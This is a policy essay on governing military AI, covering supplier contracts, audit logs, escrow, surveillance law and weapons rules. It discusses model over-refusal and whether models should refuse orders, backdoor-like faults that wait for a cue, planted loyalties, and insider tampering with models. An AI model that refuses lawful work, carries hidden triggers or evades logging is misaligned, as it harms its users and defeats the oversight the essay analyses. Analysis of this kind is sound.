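A military that uses a supplier's hosted service can ask for the model's weights to be held in escrow instead of asking for its own copy. A neutral third party keeps the weights and hands them over if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt or ends the service. Even a military that already has the weights could benefit from escrow for the training data, code and notes needed to maintain the model. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 government audit which found that missing rights to technical data had limited the US military's plans for maintaining the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, among others. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to help its buyers obtain the rights they need over AI systems.

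Escrow creates another copy of the system's files for spies to steal, and the parties may disagree about whether the conditions for release have been met. The contract should specify who decides this and by what deadline. Even with all the files, the government might be unable to train a successor without the supplier's researchers.

Models with downloadable weights avoid the need for escrow. Marks (2026), a retired general, recommends them in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* because a government can run, inspect and adapt them itself. Marks also warns that closed suppliers can change their models overnight, but this applies only to hosted services. Inspectors may still miss a fault planted in downloadable weights.

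### Open interfaces, public categories and separate assessments

Open interfaces are published rules for how programs exchange data, which let a customer replace one part of a system without rebuilding the rest. American law requires them for major defence programmes, but Kamien points out that they don't settle what the data means. One platform might label a unit "ready" if it can deploy within 72 hours, while another requires only that its vehicles work. This mismatch could go unnoticed for years because exchanging the word "ready" would not produce an error message.

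Kamien therefore wants the government to own the categories as well as the data. A board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars would approve definitions and could review and reverse any change. Congress has created a process for setting common definitions under the Pentagon's chief data officer, but Kamien says the most important command platforms have yet to join it. An experiment in the 2010s to turn military doctrine into machine-readable definitions showed that this is hard because doctrine leaves room for judgment, while software requires exact thresholds. A board could also take months to agree on a definition that a unit needs within a day.

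Separating intelligence assessment from command advice is meant to keep one misreading, or a commander's preference, from influencing every later step. The intelligence staff would finish its assessment, including any doubts, before the planning tool received it, and the tool couldn't edit it. Nobody would tell the assessing model which option the commander favoured. If both steps use the same model, though, it could still misread the same word twice. The separation also takes time, during which a mobile launcher may leave, so a headquarters would probably reserve the full procedure for targets that can't move and decisions where a mistake would be especially serious.

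### Independent tests and records

Before an update goes live, somebody who neither sells the model nor wants it quickly should try it on past cases. Even a large test misses rare faults. If a model makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 cases, the chance that n random cases don't reveal it is

0.999ⁿ,

which only falls to 5% after about 3,000 cases. A fault that waits for a particular cue could survive any number of random tests.

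Testing also conflicts with the push for speed. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on that strategy, warns that the Pentagon is relying more on the judgment of its procurement staff while retirements, buyouts and job cuts reduce their number. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, objected to proposals in an annual defence bill that would have weakened requirements to test whether products do what contractors promise.

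Logs help after something has gone wrong, provided the people under investigation can't rewrite them. One method gives each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Each log entry's fingerprint depends on the entries before it, so changing Monday's entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the unit sends the latest fingerprint to an outside inspector each night, it can't replace Monday's entry on Friday undetected. The inspector also needs a copy of the entries, because the unit could still delete them all.

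A log like this shows that nobody changed an entry afterwards, but not that the entry was true. An officer can also keep the worst part of the work out of the log by doing it on another computer. Because a complete log reveals everything an intelligence service has asked about, the outside copy needs protection as good as the original's.

### The "decision sovereignty" architecture

Wei and Shu combine many of these safeguards in a design with six layers:

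1. An input layer records where data came from and how reliable it is.
2. A model layer contains one or more replaceable models, which write summaries or suggest options.
3. An orchestration layer decides which model gets each task and what happens if it is unsure or unavailable.
4. A review layer applies the state's restrictions and sends some cases to people.
5. An authorisation layer requires a designated person or body to approve any consequential action.
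6. An audit layer records the model, its version, its instructions and any human intervention, and allows a quick return to an earlier version.

The state owns the functions above the models, from routing to logging. Every model's output goes into a common format before it reaches those functions. That format would have preserved the yellow warnings in the earlier example when the model changed. The design also requires fallback modes, because a system that shuts down when a model is unavailable may be safe but leaves the staff without its support.

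Wei and Shu also describe a subtler form of dependence, in which staff adapt their expectations to what the dominant model does easily. If the model writes excellent summaries but handles disagreement between sources badly, analysts may stop asking about disagreement, and switching models wouldn't immediately change that habit.

A state that replaces its language model but keeps the same privately owned platform regains only part of its control. The table applies Wei and Shu's six types of control to this case.

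| Type of control | What changing the model achieves | What the platform's owner may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Little | Which categories and alerts count as grounds for action |
| Routing | A choice of models | The software that assigns tasks |
| Version | Freedom from one model company's schedule | The platform's own updates |
| Constraints | Freedom from one model's refusals | Permissions and thresholds |
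| Audit | Little | What the log records and who can read it |
| Final action | None, since a commander already approves | Which options appear, and in what order |

When the Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to other models, it gained mainly in the second, third and fourth rows of the table. It could gain more without writing a whole platform by renting the software but keeping its categories, permissions and logs in a form that a competitor's platform could load. To prove that this works, it could run an exercise in which another company's platform loads them and the staff keep working. There seems to be no public report of such an exercise with Maven.

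The design is untested, and it is the public version of a proprietary scheme. Wei and Shu don't disclose that scheme's mechanisms, so outsiders can't judge how well they would work. The design is a sensible protection against suppliers, and most of it is good engineering. It is much weaker against a government that abuses the system, because that government would own the restrictions, the approvals and the logs.

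### What the contracts allow

Since Hegseth's January memo, the Pentagon's standard has been that it may use a model for all lawful purposes. The agreements differ mainly in what they add to that standard and in who controls the filters.

| Supplier | Basic rule | Stated limits | Refusals and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | Its own usage terms | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Trained refusals, but no filter able to intervene in Claude Gov |
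| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI keeps control, by its own account |
| Google | All lawful uses | Not for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google helps adjust them at the government's request |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None publicly known | Not publicly known |

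The xAI entry comes from Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Google's contract terms are known mostly from press reports. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports the clause about adjusting filters and the previously mentioned lack of a veto. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

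OpenAI has published more of its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and they are less restrictive than its summary of them. The summary forbids using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause itself does so only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control (see the next section). OpenAI says the Pentagon must follow the policies in force when the contract was signed, even if they later change. The company also supplies its models only through the cloud, so a drone that loses its data link can't use them.

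OpenAI set out a broader policy in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* in July 2026. The company won't support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight. The accompanying post, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), calls OpenAI's three contractual limits consistent with these principles. But under the principles, human judgment doesn't require a human decision on every action, as long as people choose the type of target, area, duration and other constraints. On that reading, a commander could release drones to attack any rocket launcher in a ten-kilometre square for two hours. OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of targeting systems but doesn't rule them out.

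In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the government procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) makes the most thorough case against relying on such clauses. She points to the amendment OpenAI announced on 2 March, which bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. The amendment covers personal data bought from brokers, which had been one of Anthropic's main worries. But if an analyst asks for everyone in contact with a foreign suspect, and 300 of the names belong to Americans, the Pentagon could say it hadn't intended to watch them. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance or controls such incidental results.

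Suppliers' remedies also tend to come too late. Under ordinary procurement rules, a supplier that objects to how the government uses its product usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. The Pentagon's 2025 prototype deal with Anthropic was a more flexible agreement, under which the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. If a model reaches the military through Palantir, the model company's rights may depend on its contract with Palantir instead. A supplier can end a contract, but by then the misuse has happened. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

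Tillipman considers OpenAI's technical safeguards potentially more useful than its contract clauses, because a filter can block a request before any harm occurs. But if the filter blocks something lawful, it is unclear whether the filter or the "all lawful purposes" clause prevails. Hegseth's memo tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system during an operation. The contract's wording supports that explanation better than the technical arrangements do. If OpenAI really runs and updates the filters, it has more practical power over a live operation than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

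Dario Amodei dismissed OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The phrase seems too harsh if the filters work as OpenAI describes, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

### Who can check compliance

OpenAI says its filters and security-cleared staff let it verify that the Pentagon respects its limits. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news outlet obtained by suing the government. The February amendment to OpenAI's contract allows the company's engineers to work inside military commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released Google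 and xAI documents contain no such section, but the Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which could contain one.

An engineer in a headquarters will notice some kinds of misuse, but probably sees only the tools they are helping with. Their job is to make the system useful, and the military can end their access. If they see a breach, secrecy law may prevent them from describing it to journalists or to colleagues without clearance. OpenAI accepts in its principles that its visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings.

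The military sees the most of how the system is used, but it would be checking itself. A dependable inspector would need security clearance, the full logs, and a career that depends on neither the unit using the system nor the supplier. No supplier can create such an inspector's post by contract alone, but a contract can require the system to keep those logs.

### Whether a model should refuse unlawful orders

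Many countries require soldiers to disobey an order that is plainly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. If a model takes over work from people who could have refused, there is a good argument for building some of that duty into the model. The refusal would apply to every copy of the model at once, and testers could check it before deployment. It would also work on an isolated network, where the supplier cannot see how the model is used.

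The Pentagon, by contrast, has pushed for models that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after the Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase in a draft, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. The corresponding passage in the later contract is blacked out.

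Even if the phrase had been kept, it wouldn't necessarily have meant a model that helps with crimes. Intelligence analysts routinely read about bombings and need a model that will translate the material. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, nevertheless takes the phrase to mean few or no safeguards. She also objects to private companies deciding what restrictions apply in war, because she considers that a state's responsibility. Both objections make sense if public law sets the limits.

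Refusals are unreliable partly because unlawful orders are rare. A model might receive a million requests a month, ten of them plainly unlawful. If it refuses nine of those ten and 0.1% of the rest, it blocks about 1,000 lawful requests, so 99% of its refusals are mistakes. Marks cites reports that the public version of Fable 5 refused basic questions about mitochondria. A ship's crew under missile attack can't ask again later, as a student can. An enemy that learns which words trigger refusals could also put them in its radio messages.

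A model often lacks the facts it needs to tell whether an order is unlawful. If a user asks it to find the addresses of 40 people and lies about who they are, it can't tell whether they are militants or opposition politicians. In South Korea's martial-law crisis, a model would have had to decide whether its orders were lawful on the night martial law was declared, four months before the Constitutional Court ruled on the declaration.

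The case for having the AI system refuse requests is strongest for a short public list of acts that a democracy's forces have almost no urgent reason to commit, such as arresting legislators to prevent a vote or tracking journalists for their reporting. Mistakenly refusing one of these requests would usually cause only a delay. For targeting in war, where a delay of minutes can matter and lawfulness depends on facts outside the conversation, a warning and a quick referral to a military lawyer seem safer than a flat refusal. Legislators should write the list rather than the supplier, which would answer much of the objection to a private company making these judgments. The list wouldn't stop a government that can retrain the model or replace it with one that refuses less.

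### Controls inside the company

Inside the company, the main danger is that an employee or executive secretly changes a military model. Requiring two people to approve each change helps only if the person proposing the change can't choose the reviewer. Suppose two of a laboratory's 40 qualified engineers are conspiring. If one proposes a change and picks the other as reviewer, the change passes. If the system picks a reviewer at random from the other 39, it chooses the accomplice less than 3% of the time, and every rejected attempt leaves a record. An honest but hurried reviewer might still approve the change. Executives who can override the system are a harder problem, so the final approval for a military model should include somebody outside the company, such as a government tester.

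Outside evaluators based in an AI laboratory could see training data and discarded model versions that a customer never receives. America's nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants and rotates them so that they don't become too close to the operator. Evaluators at an AI laboratory would need similar rules, as well as clearance to examine the military version. They would be well placed to notice a planted loyalty but would learn little about how an army later used the model. Under the 2025 contracts, the companies were instead asked to forecast the risks of their own products, which Khlaaf calls a conflict of interest.

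Companies can also refuse work before they build anything. Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware, but it later signed the classified agreement despite a protest letter from hundreds of employees. OpenAI added its surveillance amendment within days of a backlash from the public and its own staff. Internal pressure can therefore change a contract, but it is unreliable. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that states should use purchasing rules, alongside companies' internal governance, to influence how companies design military AI. A contract could, for instance, require random review of changes.

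### When a supplier withdraws during an operation

In a hypothetical evacuation, a fleet is taking 30,000 civilians out of a port within range of enemy missiles. A model on its supplier's servers translates 6,000 intercepted messages a day and drafts the threat assessment that the planning tools use, until the supplier cuts off access on the third night.

Without preparation, the fleet must rely on 12 linguists who can each translate 60 messages a day. Together they translate 720, which leaves 88% of the messages unread. The map and the image recognition still work, but a message about moving a launcher may go unread until after the launch. One planning tool stops with an error, while another keeps showing yesterday's assessment without marking it as out of date. The fleet's lawyers may find a clause that obliges the supplier to continue the service, but enforcing it could take days. The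 admiral has to slow the evacuation or accept more risk.

If the fleet runs a fixed copy under a licence that survives a dispute, very little changes that night, except that the supplier's engineers stop answering calls and the next update won't arrive. If the fleet relies on a hosted service but has rehearsed with a second supplier, it switches to that supplier's model, and the common format keeps its tools working. The last rehearsal showed that the second model misses more warnings in the local dialect, so the linguists concentrate on the 700 messages a day from missile units. Each assessment now shows its time and the model that produced it. The plan fails if both models depend on the same cloud company and it has withdrawn too.

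The supplier might withdraw because it had learned that officers were using the model to identify the government's opponents among the evacuees and leave them behind. The licence, the spare model and the common format would then help the officers continue. The spare model might refuse if its training covered such a request and the officers described it honestly. If it complied, the log would contain the evidence, but that would help the people on the quay only if an inspector outside the fleet read the log before the last ship left.

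## Safeguards in law and public oversight

An outside inspector can read a military's logs only if the law gives them access. American law limits some kinds of surveillance and some weapons, but most of those limits are older than language models. They are poorly suited to cases where a model combines information that the government obtained lawfully, or advises a commander who then gives the order.

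### What the Fourth Amendment covers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so the police usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause. For decades, courts made an exception for information that people had given to a company, such as the phone numbers they dialled. The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, almost 13,000 points, without a warrant. By five votes to four, the Court held that getting seven days or more of such records is a search and normally requires a warrant.

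The Supreme Court called its decision in *Carpenter* narrow and said it did not address collection for national security. The case also concerned records that the government had forced a company to hand over, and government lawyers treat buying records differently. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data sold on the open market. The agency had searched purchased location data on Americans' phones five times in two and a half years.

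In Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight compares intelligence agencies' purchases of phone users' data to a police officer paying a landlord to get into a flat. The comparison is a little unfair, since phone users have usually agreed to share some of their data, though few can know that an intelligence agency might buy it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to ban most of these purchases, but the Senate did not take it up.

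### How lawful pieces become a profile

Suppose an agency becomes interested in an American nurse who runs a local group opposed to the war with Iran. The nurse is fictional, but the sources in the table are real.

| Source | What it shows about her | Does a judge approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone locations from a data broker | Home, church, two visits to a cancer clinic | No |
| Number-plate records from a camera company | Whose cars were outside her group's meetings | Usually not |
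| Public posts | Her opinions and friends | No |
| Consumer records from another broker | Debts and past addresses | No |
| Emails to a cousin in Tehran whom the NSA is watching | Family worries, travel plans | Not for her individually |

An agency can use a model to join a person's records, including months of location data, in minutes. The agency then knows about her health, faith, politics, money and family, and no judge has seen the combined records. The police would need a warrant to order her phone company to supply the same location data.

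The broker's records don't include her name, but that does little to protect her. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate locations, each with a time, were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users. Records of her at home and at the hospital would provide two of those four points.

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies to keep records of how Americans use their free-speech rights, and Pentagon rules allow its intelligence staff to collect information on Americans only for listed reasons. If officials wanted the profile because she protests, they would probably be breaking these rules. But they could cite her cousin as a foreign-intelligence reason, perhaps sincerely, and an outsider would struggle to show that it wasn't their real reason.

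Some judges have argued that many harmless observations can together amount to a search. Five Supreme Court justices expressed sympathy for this idea in a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a car, and the Court built on it in *Carpenter*. Courts have not settled whether it applies to a profile made from purchased data. More than two dozen advocacy groups want Congress to settle the matter by closing the "data broker loophole". In a November letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, they argue that AI makes this more urgent because it makes compiling such data cheaper.

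### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the NSA and other agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. Once a year, a special court, the FISA Court, approves the categories of intelligence they may seek and the rules for choosing targets and handling messages. Analysts then choose the individual targets. They may not target Americans, but they do collect what Americans write to a target, and officials may later search the collected messages for an American by name without a warrant.

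Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it has continued. The FISA Court approved the year's programme in March, and its orders run until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to the Banner and Backbone newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which draws on reports from several news outlets. He still wants a quick renewal because companies might stop complying.

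The House voted 235–191 in April to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill. By late November Congress had not renewed the law. Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which would probably prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January, expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702".

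The FBI has a poor record in its searches on Americans. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, cites a 2022 opinion in which the FISA Court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. FBI Director Kash Patel now says over 99% of the bureau's searches comply with the rules.

That figure may leave out some of the worst cases. In March 2026 the FISA Court objected to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. The ruling is still secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an advocacy piece, argues that auditors never saw these searches because nobody logged them as searches. If the FBI logged 10,000 searches, 1% of them improper, and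 analysts used filters to run another 5,000 unlogged searches, half of them improper, the reported compliance rate would be 99% but the true rate would be about 83%.

A language model could make this problem much larger. If an analyst asks it to summarise what a foreign target's contacts are worried about, the model may read dozens of Americans' emails even though nobody typed an American's name. Unless the rules count this as a search of each person's messages, the request could leave only one harmless-looking entry in the log.

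### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. The directive doesn't require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each target, but people must decide how, when, where and why to use it. They must also use it with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

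The other requirements are more concrete. Operators need training and controls they can understand. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get input from a person before continuing. Senior officials must approve weapons that fall under the special review before formal development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this for "urgent military need". The defence authorisation for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

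The directive does not seem to have changed in 2026, but the Pentagon wants to change it. Emil Michael told senators in May that it "absolutely needs updating", citing enemy capabilities and lessons from Iran. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* also quotes Senator Joni Ernst's figures for the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous-warfare group, which would rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. The directive is Pentagon policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, but it has to notify the defence committees within 30 days.

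The directive governs weapons, and a language model that summarises reports or ranks targets in a system like Maven is not a weapon. If the model recommends striking a lorry beside a farm and an officer approves after a few seconds, an ordinary guided bomb can carry out the strike without anyone reviewing the model under the directive. The law of war still applies to the officer. The directive also excludes cyber operations, so it does not cover an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network.

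### Law, proposals and promises in 2026

Several American measures of 2026 deal with these gaps, but few of them bind anybody yet. The table gives their status in late November.

| Measure | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation for fiscal 2026 | Law | In force, with its main AI deadlines in 2027 and 2028 |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Presidential order to agencies | Issued on 5 June |
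| Executive Order 14409 | Presidential order to agencies | Issued, with voluntary testing for companies |
| Defence authorisation for fiscal 2027 | Proposal | Under negotiation between the House and Senate |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Proposal | Put forward in the Senate in October |
| Review of commercial AI on classified networks | Internal study | Due to start by 26 November and last up to a year |
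| White House accord | Promise | Signed on 29 September, unenforceable |

The fiscal 2026 law requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that companies release new frontier models many times a year. The timetable is slow enough that the Pentagon adopted Claude and then moved most of its classified work to other models before any such assessment was due. The law's definition of a major system also excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year. A tool that helps 12 planners choose the most sensitive targets could therefore escape the assessment required for a popular travel assistant.

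Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers. This should reduce dependence on one company, but Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how the agencies would coordinate the memorandum with the slower assessment rules.

Executive Order 14409 provides for testing of AI models, but a company can decline to take part. The testing can help find faults in the models of willing companies, but it is much less useful when a company has something to hide. A president can also cancel an executive order at any time, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rules.

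The strongest proposed rules on force are in the Senate committee's version of the fiscal 2027 bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write into law the principle of human judgment and the existing review. Covered systems would have to let people intervene and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. If the final definition of a covered system includes software that only recommends targets, those records would close part of the gap in the directive. The bill would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The Pentagon office that would check these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

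The committee's text has weaker protections against domestic surveillance than several rival bills. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, one of those bills, would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to profile people solely for constitutionally protected activities, and would protect staff who report misuse (MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*). An agency might get round the word "solely" by citing an additional reason for the profiling, as in the example of the nurse's cousin.

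The House committee's version of the defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its own bill, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan's *US SB4784*, 2026). Congress could still drop any of these clauses from the final text.

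The October bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand focuses on suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would generally cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and report any theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a serious flaw or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that it was material. Every 90 days, they would also have to confirm that their information was still accurate.

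Through these reports, the Pentagon would have learned of events like the Hugging Face break-in, but perhaps not quickly. The bill's reporting period starts only when a company recognises the problem, which took OpenAI about a week, so a company that monitors its models badly has longer to report. Because the companies report to the Pentagon, the bill would do little to reveal misuse by the Pentagon.

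In the review that Michael ordered on 27 October, MeriTalk reports, an advisory board will study how commercial AI and cloud companies can get onto classified networks, including whether one security approval could serve several parts of the Pentagon. A shared approval could let a second supplier in sooner, but it could also spread an undetected fault to every office that relied on it. The board will advise on how to manage AI models, but its task does not include investigating past operations.

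The White House accord has the broadest list of signatories but the least legal force. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed it, and that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can order a company to comply with it. Investors and customers may still care if a company breaks its public promise.

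### Who can inspect a secret system

Courts have the most power to stop an unlawful programme, but only if somebody brings a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government would intercept their messages. Secrecy made this almost impossible to prove. People facing criminal charges have a better chance of bringing a challenge, since prosecutors must tell them if evidence came from the programme. In one such case, a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches had violated the Fourth Amendment, but she allowed the evidence.

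The FISA Court can examine secret programmes without waiting for someone to sue, and it has repeatedly criticised the intelligence agencies. It normally hears only from the government, though it can appoint an outside lawyer to argue the other side, and it relies heavily on the agencies to report their own mistakes. It has no role in strikes abroad, which American courts generally refuse to review.

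Congress can demand documents, question officials and withhold money. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a milder form of pressure in the Senate bill, which would restrict some officials' travel until they met specified objectives. But members have limited time and few technical staff. The fiscal 2026 law required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April, and three months later Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it existed.

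Secrecy also keeps lawmakers from telling voters what they have learned. According to Banner and Backbone, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence have given Congress four recent reports on compliance with Section 702 but declassified none of them. They also missed a September deadline for declassifying the FISA Court's ruling on filters. Himes nevertheless calls Section 702 the "most rigorously overseen" intelligence programme. He may be right that it gets more scrutiny than the others, but that would be worrying, given how long the filters went unlogged.

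Congressional oversight may become more active in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They have promised to scrutinize Pentagon contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). An opposition majority has more reason to look for abuses by a president than his own party does, but this incentive disappears whenever one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

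Inspectors general work inside agencies and can read records that outsiders can't. One inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the government's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The review was possible because officials had made sworn statements that someone could check line by line. A database search leaves only a log entry, as Locke Step points out, so a reviewer would have no sworn statements to check.

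The president can remove an inspector general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The defence secretary can also block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general into intelligence or operational plans, though Congress must be told. The inspector general's office has kept some independence. In December 2025 it reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had declined an interview, had broken Pentagon rules by using his personal phone to send details of a planned strike in Yemen.

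The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five seats and access to classified records, is a plausible inspector for AI surveillance, but its remit is mainly counterterrorism and it can only recommend changes. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member and no quorum. The board's staff still produced a report on Section 702 in April 2026. A staff report can reveal useful facts, but it carries less weight than findings signed by members of both parties.

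Outside auditors may understand the models better than any of these bodies, but they can examine only what the company or agency allows. METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI cooperated. An auditor under the White House accord, like the resident evaluators discussed earlier, would probably see little of how the military used a model, and could lose future work by embarrassing whoever hired it.

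Public debate can't provide effective oversight if the safeguards are secret. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was discussing secret safety measures with companies while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. There are good reasons to hide a filter's exact settings from an enemy, but it is harder to justify hiding from the public who inspects the filter and how often it fails.

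### The European exemption

The European Union has a much broader AI law than the United States. But its AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. EU governments insisted on the exemption because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so the Act applies when a police force uses a military analysis tool to investigate burglaries. A company that sells a frontier model to European businesses must also document it, test it for serious risks and protect it against theft, whether or not an army uses the same model. An army may therefore benefit from civilian rules that don't apply to its own work, but it may lose that benefit if it orders a model that nobody else uses.

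European courts cover some of what the Act leaves out. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's former system for bulk interception violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body approved it. Germany's Constitutional Court had gone further in 2020, holding that the constitution protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by Germany's foreign intelligence service. American courts have generally not extended the Fourth Amendment to foreigners abroad. Germany then created an Independent Control Council, whose judicial members must approve certain surveillance in advance and can stop it. The council is a stronger check than the American privacy board, which cannot block surveillance.

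None of these courts or councils routinely inspects a targeting system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges most European states to review the legality of any new weapon or "means or method of warfare". Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers software that only advises a commander. A European language model that ranks targets could therefore go unreviewed for nearly the same reason as an American one.
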